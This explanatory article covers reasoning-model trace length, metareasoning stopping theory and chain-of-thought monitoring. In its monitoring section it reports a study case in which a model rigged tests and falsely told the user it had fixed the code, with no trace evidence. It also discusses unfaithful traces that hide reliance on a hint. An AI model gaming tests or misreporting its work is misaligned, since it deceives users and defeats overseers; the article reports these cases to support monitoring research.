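# When reasoning models should stop thinking and what truncation does to oversight

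## How does a reasoning model think, stop and get monitored?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Writing a trace helps most in mathematics, programming and other work with many steps, and the leading models of 2026 all do it. These models often keep reasoning after they have reached the answer, and sometimes they repeat the same lines until something external cuts them off. Every extra line adds delay and expense, so developers and users have good reason to want shorter traces.

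Developers also read the trace, usually with the help of a second model, for signs that the first is cheating at its task or deceiving its user. A trace that ends early may leave them less to read, so the length of a trace matters for oversight as well as for the quality of the answer. The theory of metareasoning weighs how much each further computation would improve the answer against the time and resources it takes, but doesn't account for oversight unless someone adds it.

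### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step, it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software called a sampler picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A reasoning model first writes its reasoning, called the trace, in a thinking block. A special token called the end marker closes the block, and the answer follows.

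*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The thinking block, in summary, uses Euclid's method, which repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the remainder until the remainder is zero: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the greatest common divisor. The thinking block then ends, and the answer follows.

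Ordinarily, a reasoning model stops thinking when it produces an end marker, which it predicts like any other token, with no separate mechanism deciding that the thinking is done. After the third division, the model might give the end marker a probability of 0.7 and "Wait" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. If the sampler draws "Wait", the model starts a new stretch of reasoning, and the next real chance to stop comes at the end of that stretch. If the end marker has a probability of 0.7 at every such point, the trace has about one chance in 400 of running past five of them. If the probability is 0.05, the trace reaches twenty such points on average before it stops. In terms of token probabilities, overthinking means giving the end marker too little probability at points where the answer is already settled.

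The sampler also affects when the model stops thinking. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is its main setting, the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.6 and the end marker 0.4. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 lowers the end marker's probability to 0.31, and 2 raises it to 0.45. Greedy decoding, the limit at temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, so here it would always write "Wait", even though the model gave the end marker a probability of 0.4.

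Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for why reasoning traces get so long. In this stage of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Attempts in which the model rechecks a sum or tries a second method tend to be right more often, so those habits spread and the traces grow. In the simplest version of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward after 20,000 tokens as after 200, and an idle sentence in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The model is therefore under strong pressure to be right but almost none to stop, unless a developer adds it.

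### Four things called shortening

Work on shorter reasoning covers four different operations, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others. The divisor problem shows how they differ.

A monitor can read only part of the trace. The model writes all three divisions and answers 21, but the monitor sees only the first division, perhaps to save resources. This does not change the model's behaviour, because the trace is cut only for the monitor, after the model has finished.

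Software can cut the reasoning short by inserting the end marker itself, for example after the first division, 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. This technique is called budget forcing, a name that also covers suppressing the marker to make a model think longer. After the cut, the model has to answer from a half-finished calculation. It may give 147, which is wrong, or it may carry out the two missing divisions inside the answer, in which case the cut has moved the reasoning but hardly shortened it. A cruder method caps the whole output and stops generation when the cap is reached, so the user may get no answer.

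Many models let the user choose an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", but the model still places the end marker itself. Anthropic explains in *Steering thinking* that its system writes the chosen effort level into the prompt, so the model reads the setting as text. At low effort, Claude might do the three divisions in a single line or, since the question is simple, skip the thinking block and write 21 straight away.

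Finally, a developer can train the model to be brief, commonly by adding a length penalty to the training reward so that it favours short traces. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and every token of the trace subtracts 0.001. A 60-token solution of the divisor problem then scores 0.94 and a 15-token one scores 0.985, and over many thousands of problems the model shifts towards shorter traces. Because training changes the model itself, the brevity carries over to every later conversation, whether or not the user asked for it. The penalty also applies equally to every token, including those a reader would have wanted. If the model took its answer from a hint in the question, a sentence saying so lengthens the trace and therefore lowers the reward.

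Hiding the second half of a finished trace shows an experimenter where in the trace the evidence is, but not how the same model would have reasoned under a length penalty or what it would have answered with half the tokens.

### What a monitor does

A monitor is a model or a person that reads another model's trace, actions or answers to detect a specified behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, distinguishes three kinds of monitor by what they can read. The first reads only the trace. The second reads only the actions, meaning the final answer and any use of tools, such as running a program. The third reads everything, and the researchers generally use this kind in practice.

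One of their test cases shows why the trace is worth reading. They give a model a programming task that cannot be done honestly and test the result automatically. If the tests pass, the model must have tampered with something. In one run, the model rigged the tests and told the user it had made the fix, and the trace gave no hint of this. In another, the trace included the thought that a certain trick "within solution is arguably cheating", which a monitor reading the trace can catch. Across their test suite, monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the actions.

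*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning is in effect a search for the chains of thought that best help the model earn its reward, so the trace should contain thinking that the model really uses. And when developers do not penalize anything written in the trace, training gives the model little incentive to keep its plans out of it. The argument is sensible, but it depends on how the model is trained, and Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to fear that traces will become less informative.

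They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions. It depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, if a model reasons honestly in French and the monitor can't read French, the reasoning may contain all the information the monitor needs, but the monitor can't use it. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects the internal workings that actually determined the model's answer.

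If the divisor problem came with a note saying "a colleague gets 21", a model might take 21 from the note and then write out the three divisions as if they had produced it. The trace would be unfaithful even though its arithmetic was correct. A monitor checking for reliance on the note would miss it, but one checking for arithmetic errors would still work on the same text. Monitorability therefore always depends on the property being monitored. A trace can also be quite unfaithful and still be monitorable. If a model writes that it will rewrite the tests because time is short, the stated motive may be false, but a monitor can still detect the tampering. This is why Guan and colleagues think that, in most practical cases, controlling AI systems doesn't require proof of faithfulness.

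To measure monitorability they use a score called g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 answers involve cheating, and a monitor flags 80 of those and leaves 855 of the other 900 unflagged, its rates are 0.80 and 0.95, and its score is their product, 0.76. A monitor that flags everything catches all 100 cases of cheating but scores zero, because its true negative rate is zero. A monitor that flags nothing also scores zero, even though it is right about 900 of the 1,000 answers. Flagging each answer with 50% probability scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, which is the highest average that random flagging can reach. Flagging a random tenth of the answers, for example,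 scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average.

G-mean² is more suitable here than F1, a standard score that combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, because F1 depends on how often a model misbehaves. A monitor with true positive and true negative rates of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all answers involve cheating. If only one answer in a hundred does, half of the monitor's flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to 0.66, although it is no worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. This stability matters when comparing a model at low and high effort, because the rate of cheating may well change with effort. Using g-mean², Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor.

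All of this requires access to the trace, which customers of the large providers mostly lack. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and on its newer models it returns an empty thinking block unless the user asks for the summary. OpenAI and Google also hide the raw reasoning and supply summaries on request. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it showed the raw thinking and gave trust as its first reason. For its 2025 comparison with other companies' models, OpenAI used three that gave access to the full trace: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. A customer who wants to monitor a leading hosted model today has to rely on another model's summary and cannot check what it left out, so results about raw traces describe monitoring that the developer can do but the customer cannot.

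### What users can set in current models

In 2025 a user could often give a model a thinking budget, a limit on the tokens in its trace. By autumn 2026 the leading hosted models had largely moved to effort settings, under which the model decides how long to think. Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* that Fable 5.2 always thinks adaptively and that a request with a token budget will return an error. The older Claude Opus 4.5 still accepts a budget. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the effort value "none", but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra accepts it. Google documents named thinking levels for its Gemini 3 models in *Gemini thinking*. It keeps token budgets for the older Gemini 2.5 series but warns that the model might overshoot or undershoot them, so such a budget is closer to a request for less effort than to cutting the trace off.

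| Model | What the user sets | Default | Can the user switch thinking off? | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | effort, five levels | high | no | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | effort | medium | no | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | effort, low to max | medium | no | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | effort, none to max | medium | yes | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | level: low, medium or high | medium | no | Google |
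| Gemini 2.5 Pro | budget, 128 to 32,768 tokens | model decides | no | Google |

Models with downloadable weights offer similar controls. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* lists the full range from "none" to "max" for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that Doubleword hosts.

Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", and it does not guarantee a particular number of tokens. The hard limit still in all three companies' products is a cap on total output, including both thinking and the answer. Google notes that its cap does not change how the model allocates its thinking, so a model can reach the cap in the middle of a calculation. OpenAI warns that a response may then end before any visible text appears, though the user still pays for the reasoning, and advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

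Providers are also restricting control over sampling. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature from requests to Fable 5.2, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the user has written the beginning of the model's reply. Outside researchers therefore generally need an open-weight model to insert an end marker at a chosen point or to compare greedy decoding with a higher temperature.

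## What does metareasoning theory say about when to stop computing?

A reasoning model stops when the sampler draws an end marker, and that process doesn't calculate whether another thousand tokens would be worth generating. Metareasoning theory describes what that calculation would involve. The theory is decades older than today's language models and came from people building chess programs, medical decision aids and planners, all of which had to act before they had finished calculating.

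In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines to examine by how much examining each was likely to improve its move, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2012). Good later distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the decision-maker values an outcome. Type II also takes into account the utility lost by deliberating.

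*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) treats what is lost by computing more fully. Horvitz worked on expert systems for physicians, where a slow recommendation can do harm even if it is correct. He split the value of a computation into an object-related part, how good the best available action now looks, and an inference-related part, what the user loses through the computing itself. The net value of further computation is the increase in the first part minus the additional loss. He argued that when time is short, a crude approximation can be worth more than a complete analysis, even to someone who considers the complete analysis ideal.

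### The value of a computation

In symbols, the value of a single computation *C* is

VOC(*C*) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(*b*′)] − maxᵢ μᵢ(*b*) − cost(*C*)

Here *b* is the reasoner's current belief, and μᵢ(*b*) is the expected utility of option *i* given that belief. The middle term is the expected utility of immediately taking the option that looks best. The computation *C* will change the belief to some *b*′, which the reasoner can't know in advance, so the first term averages the expected utility of whichever option would then look best over the possible values of *b*′, weighted by their probability. The last term is the cost of *C* in the same units as the utilities.

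Suppose a chess player has two candidate moves. One is safe and wins 60% of the time. The other is a sacrifice that either wins by force or loses by force, and the player thinks these equally likely. The player can check the sacrifice before moving, but the time this takes lowers the chance of winning by 0.005, or half a percentage point. The check is right 90% of the time. Half the time its result is favourable, so the player's belief that the sacrifice wins rises to 0.9 and the player plays it. Otherwise the player makes the safe move. Before subtracting the time penalty, the average chance of winning with the check is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Acting at once would give 0.6, so the net value of the check is 0.75 − 0.6 − 0.005 = 0.145.

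All of that gain comes from the cases where the player changes moves. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999) summarises a chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, the 1991 book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that gave the theory its standard form. According to this summary, computation is pointless when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when the result cannot change the decision. By this measure, a computation is worthless if every possible result leaves the same option on top, even if the reasoner learns a great deal from it.

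The reasoner should therefore continue as long as some available computation has positive value, and act when none does. A computation may be useless alone but valuable as the start of a series, so in *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) follow Russell and Wefald and define the value of a computation *C* as the expected improvement from doing *C* and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The stopping rule is exactly right under this definition, but it is very hard to apply because the reasoner has to know the best way to continue before it can value the next step.

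### Looking one step ahead

The usual shortcut, called the myopic or single-step approximation, is to value each computation as if it were the last one allowed. This means using the formula above unchanged.

The myopic rule can go badly wrong. If the chess player's checks were right only 60% of the time and each still lowered the player's utility by 0.005, a favourable result would raise the player's belief that the sacrifice works from 0.5 to 0.6, which only ties with the safe move. An unfavourable result would lower it to 0.4. Since neither result would give the player an option better than the safe move, a single check would have a value of −0.005, and a myopic player would make the safe move immediately.

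Now suppose the player checks once, and checks again only if the first verdict is favourable. Two favourable verdicts in a row have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.26, and they raise the belief in the sacrifice to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The gain is 0.26 × (0.69 − 0.6) = 0.024. The player always pays for the first check and half the time for the second, an expected cost of 0.0075, and so comes out 0.0165 ahead. The myopic player misses this because no single check can tip the balance. (The arithmetic assumes that the checks err independently. If the second check simply repeats the first one's mistake, it adds nothing.)

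In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald show that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". They used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello, which soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from choosing better what to compute. How much harm the assumption does depends on the problem. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), Hansen and Zilberstein describe a probabilistic inference algorithm for which it is misleading. The expected improvement is flat for a while and becomes substantial only after several more steps, so a program that looks one step ahead stops before reaching it.

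### Stopping as a decision about beliefs

To look further ahead, theorists treat the whole course of thinking as a sequence of decisions. The formal tool is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states and a reward for each move. In the metalevel version, the states are the reasoner's possible beliefs. Each computation is an action that costs *c* and moves the reasoner to a new belief. One further action, written ⊥, ends deliberation and pays the expected utility of the best option at that point. The value of being in a belief state *b* is then

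V(*b*) = max{ maxᵢ μᵢ(*b*), max over *C* of ( −*c* + E[V(*b*′)] ) }

The left-hand entry is the payoff for stopping now, and the right-hand entry is the payoff for doing the best next computation and continuing optimally from there. If there is only one kind of computation, the reasoner only decides at each step whether to stop, so this is an optimal stopping problem.

The chess player's belief depends only on the lead of favourable over unfavourable verdicts, since one of each cancels out. Solving the equation shows that the player should keep checking until favourable verdicts lead by five, which puts the belief in the sacrifice at 0.88, or unfavourable ones lead by three, which puts it at 0.23.

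| Rule | Average number of checks | Chance of winning | Net of the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the safe move at once (myopic) | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Check once, and again after a favourable verdict | 1.5 | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Check until the lead is +5 or −3 (optimal) | 12.7 | 0.718 | 0.654 |

So the best policy makes nearly thirteen checks on average in a position where the myopic player makes none.

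Hay and colleagues prove a general limit on how long an optimal reasoner should expect to compute:

E[*N*] ≤ (E[maxᵢ *U*ᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ) / *c*

*N* is the number of computations and *U*ᵢ is the true utility of option *i*. The numerator is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the reasoner would do on average if it knew every option's true utility before choosing. No amount of computing can beat perfect information, so the optimal policy's net value is at most E[max *U*ᵢ] − *c* E[*N*]. It is also at least max μᵢ, because the reasoner could have stopped at once. Rearranging gives the bound. A fully informed chess player would play the sacrifice when it wins, which is half the time, and the safe move otherwise, for an average value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2, which limits the average to 40 checks. The actual average is 12.7.

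The limit applies only to the average, though. Two successive checks disagree with probability 0.48, which returns the player to the starting belief, so a run of checks can go on for any length, although long runs are exponentially rare. Hay and colleagues build an example of this kind to show that a reasoner should sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. If 40 checks have cancelled out exactly, the player has spent 0.2, the full value of perfect information at the outset. The player should still continue, because the 0.2 can't be recovered and the prospects are the same as they were at the start. A very long deliberation is therefore not by itself evidence of a bad stopping rule.

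Whether to compute at all also depends on the alternative. Hay and colleagues show that, for any given state of belief, computing is worthwhile when the value of a known alternative lies within a certain interval, and the reasoner should stop when it lies outside. If the safe move won 99% of the time, perfect information about the sacrifice would be worth just 0.005, the amount one unreliable check deducts from the payoff, so the player should not check. Nor should the player check if the safe move won 1% of the time, since they would choose the sacrifice almost regardless of the results.

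### When one step is enough

A myopic reasoner, which judges each computation as if it were the last, may stop too early but never too late, provided its estimates are right. If a computation is worth doing even as the last one, it is also worth doing when the reasoner can continue afterwards. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic policy does.

They also prove when a myopic decision to stop is correct. If the reasoner cannot leave a set of belief states by computing, and the myopic policy stops in every state of that set, then the optimal policy does too. The chess player's starting point does not meet this condition. A check there has a myopic value of −0.005, but after one favourable verdict the next check has a myopic value of 0.043, so the player can get from a state where myopic stopping looks right to one where it is plainly wrong.

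In other problems the condition eventually holds. Suppose that the sacrifice wins at some fixed but unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, and that each computation plays out one random game from the resulting position. The more games have been played, the less each new one moves the estimate. After *n* games, one more can improve the decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3), where λ is the value of the safe move. If λ is 0.6 and the cost *c* of each game is 0.005, that maximum falls to the cost at *n* = 45. No further game can be worth playing after that, so the optimal policy uses at most 45. In general, the limit is λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3. In the original example, by contrast, the unreliable checks can always move the player's belief back and forth across the range where the choice is open.

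Hansen and Zilberstein reach a similar condition in a different way. Their myopic rule is optimal if computing the value of the next step takes negligible time and if that value, once it has dropped to zero or below, never becomes positive again. The second condition holds when returns diminish, meaning that the expected gain from another step does not grow as the solution improves and the utility lost with each further unit of time does not fall. They think this covers a large class of applications, which seems fair for optimization programs that improve a solution gradually. The assumption is much riskier for problems in which a long stretch of work produces nothing useful until the last step is complete.

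Some policies look further than one step ahead without solving the whole problem. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. This policy is optimal for the chess player, who can check only the sacrifice. In simulations with 25 options, it clearly outperformed all the other policies they tested. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for computing fell, because it quickly reached a position where no single computation could change the choice. Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation as a mixture of its myopic value, which is too low, and the value of perfect information, which is too high, and a program learns how to weight them. These policies came close to optimal in three kinds of task, one of which was deciding when to stop.

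Hay and colleagues also applied their ideas to Go by modifying Pachi, a strong program of the time. The modified program chose its simulated games by estimated value of information, stopped simulating when that value fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the usual method. That method comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which every trial is an action with real consequences and the trials never end, so it has no rule for when to stop simulating and act. The win rate reflects all three changes together. The advantage of stopping early and saving simulations was largest at intermediate budgets. Stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was very small, and the saved simulations helped little in later moves when it was very large.

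### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if a user can interrupt it at any moment and get a solution, and if that solution improves with computing time. A typical example is a route planner that starts with a rough tour and keeps shortening it. To decide how long to run the algorithm, one needs a performance profile, a table of how good its solutions tend to be after each amount of time. Engineers build this table by running the algorithm on many problems and recording the results. Hansen and Zilberstein write the profile as Pr(*q* | *t*), the probability of having a solution of quality *q* at time *t*.

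Suppose the planner's average quality is 0.50 after one second, 0.70 after two, 0.80 after three and 0.84 after four, and each second of delay reduces the plan's value by 0.06. The net values are 0.44, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.60, so the best fixed allocation is three seconds.

A fixed allocation ignores how a particular run is going, so Hansen and Zilberstein use a dynamic profile, Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*), which gives the probability of reaching quality *q*ⱼ after a further Δ*t* when the current solution has quality *q*ᵢ. Suppose a run has reached 0.82 after two seconds, and runs at that level gain only 0.03 on average in the next second. Given diminishing returns, the planner should stop a second early. Without diminishing returns, one can find the best decision for every combination of time and quality by working backwards from the maximum running time. The amount of computation is proportional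 to the number of time steps multiplied by the square of the number of quality levels. Engineers do this once, in advance, and the program then only looks up whether to stop.

If each measurement of the current quality uses resources, the best policy specifies how long to run the program before the next measurement. Sometimes the best policy is to run it for a set time and stop without measuring. Hansen and Zilberstein solve jointly for how long to run and whether to measure.

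The method depends on judging how good the current solution is, and they acknowledge that this often fails. A planner can measure the length of its current tour, but the shortest possible tour might be 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another, so a length of 260 doesn't show how close the tour is to the best one. The planner can't compare the two directly, because finding the best tour is the task. It has to estimate quality from other signs, and the stopping rule is then only as good as the estimate. The same difficulty arises for a language model that can't determine whether its current answer is right.

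### What the theory takes for granted

The calculations so far treat the cost of time as known and constant. Hay and colleagues call their fixed cost per computation a simplification, and Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that no real task has a fixed time cost forever, because utilities have a finite range and losses can't grow without limit. The form of the time cost can also change which procedure is best. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline at ten seconds, the slowest is best, with a value of 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time 30% of the time and has an expected value of 0.21, so the five-second procedure is better, at 0.25.

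Metareasoning theory can weigh factors other than time. Horvitz's list of things users care about includes how clearly a system can explain its recommendation, and he counted a physician's inability to follow the machine's reasoning as a drawback of the inference. The theory therefore lets someone value a legible chain of reasoning separately from the answer it leads to, but it doesn't specify how much value to give it.

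A more demanding assumption is that the reasoner has calibrated beliefs about what further computation would reveal. The formula averages over results the reasoner has not seen yet, so results given a 60% probability should turn up 60% of the time. Suppose the chess player believes the checks are right 60% of the time, but they are right only half the time. Following the optimal rule from the table, the player makes 15 checks on average, which reduces the result by 0.075, and plays the sacrifice three times out of eight, for a net result of 0.49. Moving at once would have given 0.60. A player with the opposite error, who thinks decent checks are worthless, moves immediately and gives up 0.054. Both players apply the stopping rule perfectly, but an observer who saw only how long they thought could easily conclude that they had no stopping rule.

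The last assumption is that deciding whether to think takes no time. Finding the chess player's thresholds of +5 and −3 took some algebra, and the example leaves out the time this takes. In a real game, the player would have to do the algebra on the same clock as the checks.

### The regress and bounded optimality

If deciding when to stop thinking itself takes thought, then one must also decide when to stop that thinking, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the regress problem, and *Defeasible Decisions (2013)* calls it "Hamlet's problem". Thorstad (2022) treats it as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality: a model of rational choice that accounts for the mind's limits generates ever higher-order decisions.

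*Defeasible Decisions* avoids the regress by accepting a less than optimal decision at the highest level, and questions whether "optimal" means anything for an analysis that one could always extend. The working systems were built this way, and they did well. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used an approximation that they knew to be false in general and still won. Callaway and colleagues found their method useful in a simulated emergency even after counting the time that the metareasoning took. A rough stopping rule only has to improve results enough to justify the computation it uses, and one can measure whether it does.

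Another approach is to do the computationally intensive metareasoning beforehand. Hansen and Zilberstein's table of stopping decisions is an example. Engineers compute the table once and reuse it, so the program does almost no metareasoning when it runs. But the table fits only problems like those used to build it.

Russell and Subramanian generalize this idea and change what the theory calls optimal. They begin with perfect rationality, choosing the best action at every instant, which is impossible because choosing takes time. AI researchers had often settled for programs that would eventually return the right choice, such as a chess program that finds the best move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Good's type II rationality asks for the best combination of computing and acting in each decision, but finding that combination is often harder than the original problem. In their view, all three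 make demands that no program can meet, or that are of little use when a program meets them. They propose to optimize over programs instead:

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of V(*l*, *M*, **E**)

*M* is a machine, *L*_M is the set of all programs that can run on it, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average utility that program *l* achieves when it runs on *M* in those environments, including the effects of any delay. A program in *L*_M with the highest V is bounded-optimal. Such a program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. For example, a chess computer with 8 megabytes can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. The regress disappears because the definition doesn't require the program to justify its deliberation at a separate level. Time spent on metareasoning affects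 V in the same way as time spent on any other computation.

Someone still has to find the program, and the search may be hopeless. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. They can prove bounded optimality only for simple cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that picks from a list of procedures whose running times and quality are known. A designer searching for a better program must also decide when to stop, so the stopping problem has moved from the program to its designer. This still helps, because the designer has months to work, while the program may have only seconds.

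Bounded optimality depends on a program's average performance over a range of tasks, so the best possible program may still compute far too long on a particular problem if every program that avoids this does worse overall. To show that a program stops badly in this sense, one has to produce another program that runs on the same machine and does better on average across the same tasks, rather than point to a single overlong calculation.

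## What would a model have to know to stop at the right point?

We can apply the value of computation to a reasoning trace by pausing the model partway through and comparing two options, answering now or thinking further and answering later. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, each option is worth the probability that its answer is correct, minus a penalty for the tokens it uses.

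*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines two probabilities at a given point in a model's reasoning. Stop-now accuracy, which the paper calls the commitment, is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it were stopped there. Finishing accuracy, which the paper calls the verdict, is the probability that its final answer will be correct.

### The value of letting a trace run

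Let *S* be the stop-now accuracy, *F* the finishing accuracy, *K* the number of tokens the model is expected to write before it ends the trace itself, and λ the price of a token in points. Answering now pays *S*. Letting the trace run pays *F* − λ*K*. The difference is

value of continuing = *F* − *S* − λ*K*

Zhou and colleagues give the example of two traces that each have a 50% accuracy if the model finishes thinking. If it stops now, its accuracy is 75% in trace A and 25% in trace B. If each trace has 1,000 tokens left, with a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, finishing either one carries a penalty of 0.10. The net gain from continuing is 0.50 − 0.75 − 0.10 = −0.35 for trace A, so the model should stop, and 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 for trace B, so it should continue. With the same penalty, the model should stop even if more thinking would raise its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, because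 the gain of 0.04 is smaller than the penalty.

In the general formula for the value of computation, a reasoner with accurate beliefs can't expect to do worse by computing more, apart from the resources used, because it can always keep its original choice. A language model, however, gives whatever answer its trace leads to, so it can abandon a right answer for a wrong one. *F* can therefore be lower than *S*, and continuing can do harm even when tokens are free.

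The formula also compares stopping now with only one alternative, which is letting the model run until it ends the trace itself. Suppose stop-now accuracy is 0.60, will rise to 0.80 after another 500 tokens, and will then fall to 0.55 by the end. *F* − *S* is negative, but it would be best to continue for 500 tokens and then stop. So although a positive value is a sound reason to continue, a negative one doesn't prove that the model should stop at once.

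Researchers who know the right answers can measure both accuracies by copying the trace up to some point. They close the thinking block in one copy and ask for an answer, and let other copies run to the end. Zhou and colleagues forced an answer this way every 512 tokens while the original trace continued undisturbed. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) estimates stop-now accuracy as the share of correct answers among those sampled at each point. The result depends somewhat on how researchers ask for the answer. When Zhou and colleagues cut 160 traces short without prompting for an answer, 69% produced none.

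A deployed model has no answer key, and running every trace several times would take too much compute. It therefore has to estimate *S*, *F* and *K* from what it has written so far.

### Why a forecast of the final answer is not enough

Such estimates often come from a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Many researchers train probes to predict whether a trace will end in a correct answer. Such a probe estimates *F*, and would output 0.5 for both trace A and trace B.

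An exact forecast can't be relied on to fall steadily while a model talks itself out of a right answer, because its expected revision is always zero. Suppose the next paragraph of a trace is equally likely to open up a good method, which would raise *F* to 0.7, or run into a dead end, which would lower it to 0.3. Then *F* is now 0.5, the probability-weighted average of the two. If the dead end were three times as likely as the good method, *F* would already be 0.4. The expected revision is zero whether further thinking helps or hurts, because the forecast already includes the expected help or harm. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

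Stop-now accuracy can drift, however. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so *S* and *F* must meet. Any gap between them therefore equals the change in *S* still to come, on average:

*F* − *S* = expected sum of all remaining changes in *S*

Those changes add up to −0.25 in trace A and +0.25 in trace B. Zhou and colleagues construct the traces so that even their histories of *F* match. Both start with *S* and *F* at 0.5. At the next step, *S* moves to 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other, while *F* stays at 0.5. The last step determines whether the answer is right. Someone who watched only *F*, the forecast of final correctness, would see no difference between the traces until it was too late to act.

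A probe for final correctness can still identify traces that aren't worth finishing. Because *S* can't be negative, the gain from letting a trace run is at most *F* − λ*K*. If finishing accuracy (*F*) is 0.02 and the penalty for the remaining tokens (λ*K*) is 0.10, running to the end is a waste whatever the current answer is. But the probe can't distinguish a trace that has already reached its answer from one that is about to.

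The proof assumes an exact forecast that uses the whole trace. Real probes often read only the current activations, and Zhou and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated probe of this kind can drift. Suppose an early sign that the trace will end correctly is right 80% of the time, but the activations no longer carry that sign one step later. The probe's reading predictably falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although nothing has gone wrong with the reasoning. An exact forecast of final correctness would show no predictable movement, but when they trained probes on two small models, the readings for final correctness moved about as predictably as those for accuracy if the model stopped immediately. They could not determine whether missing information or estimation error was responsible. Whether a probe's reading holds steady or falls therefore doesn't establish whether continuing is harmful.

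### A false correction in the middle of a trace

Zhou and colleagues also separated the two accuracies experimentally. They worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on competition mathematics problems, and picked 90 points at which the model would have answered correctly if stopped. At each point they inserted into the trace a sentence in which the model appeared to announce an earlier error and replace its answer with a wrong one. The wrong answer was usually one the model had given for that problem in another run, and otherwise it was the right answer plus one.

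| | Correct before the insertion | Correct after the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Model forced to answer at once | 100% (by selection) | 32.2% |
| Model allowed to continue | 94.4% | 93.6% |

When forced to answer right after the insertion, the model gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When allowed to continue, it ended on the planted answer only 5.0% of the time. Ignoring token use, the value of continuing rose from −5.6 points to +61.4, so the right decision changed from stopping to continuing, even though the model's accuracy after it finished reasoning barely changed.

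They also tried a vaguer interruption at 96 points, saying that an earlier step was mistaken but offering no alternative. Forced answers were still correct 91.7% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from naming a specific wrong answer, which a model forced to answer immediately afterward may simply copy. The experiment shows how far the two accuracies can differ, but not how often they do so in unaltered traces. The result is still a serious problem for any rule that ends thinking as soon as the model seems to have an answer. Reasoning models often write "wait" and try out a correction, and the middle of a mistaken correction is a particularly bad place to stop.

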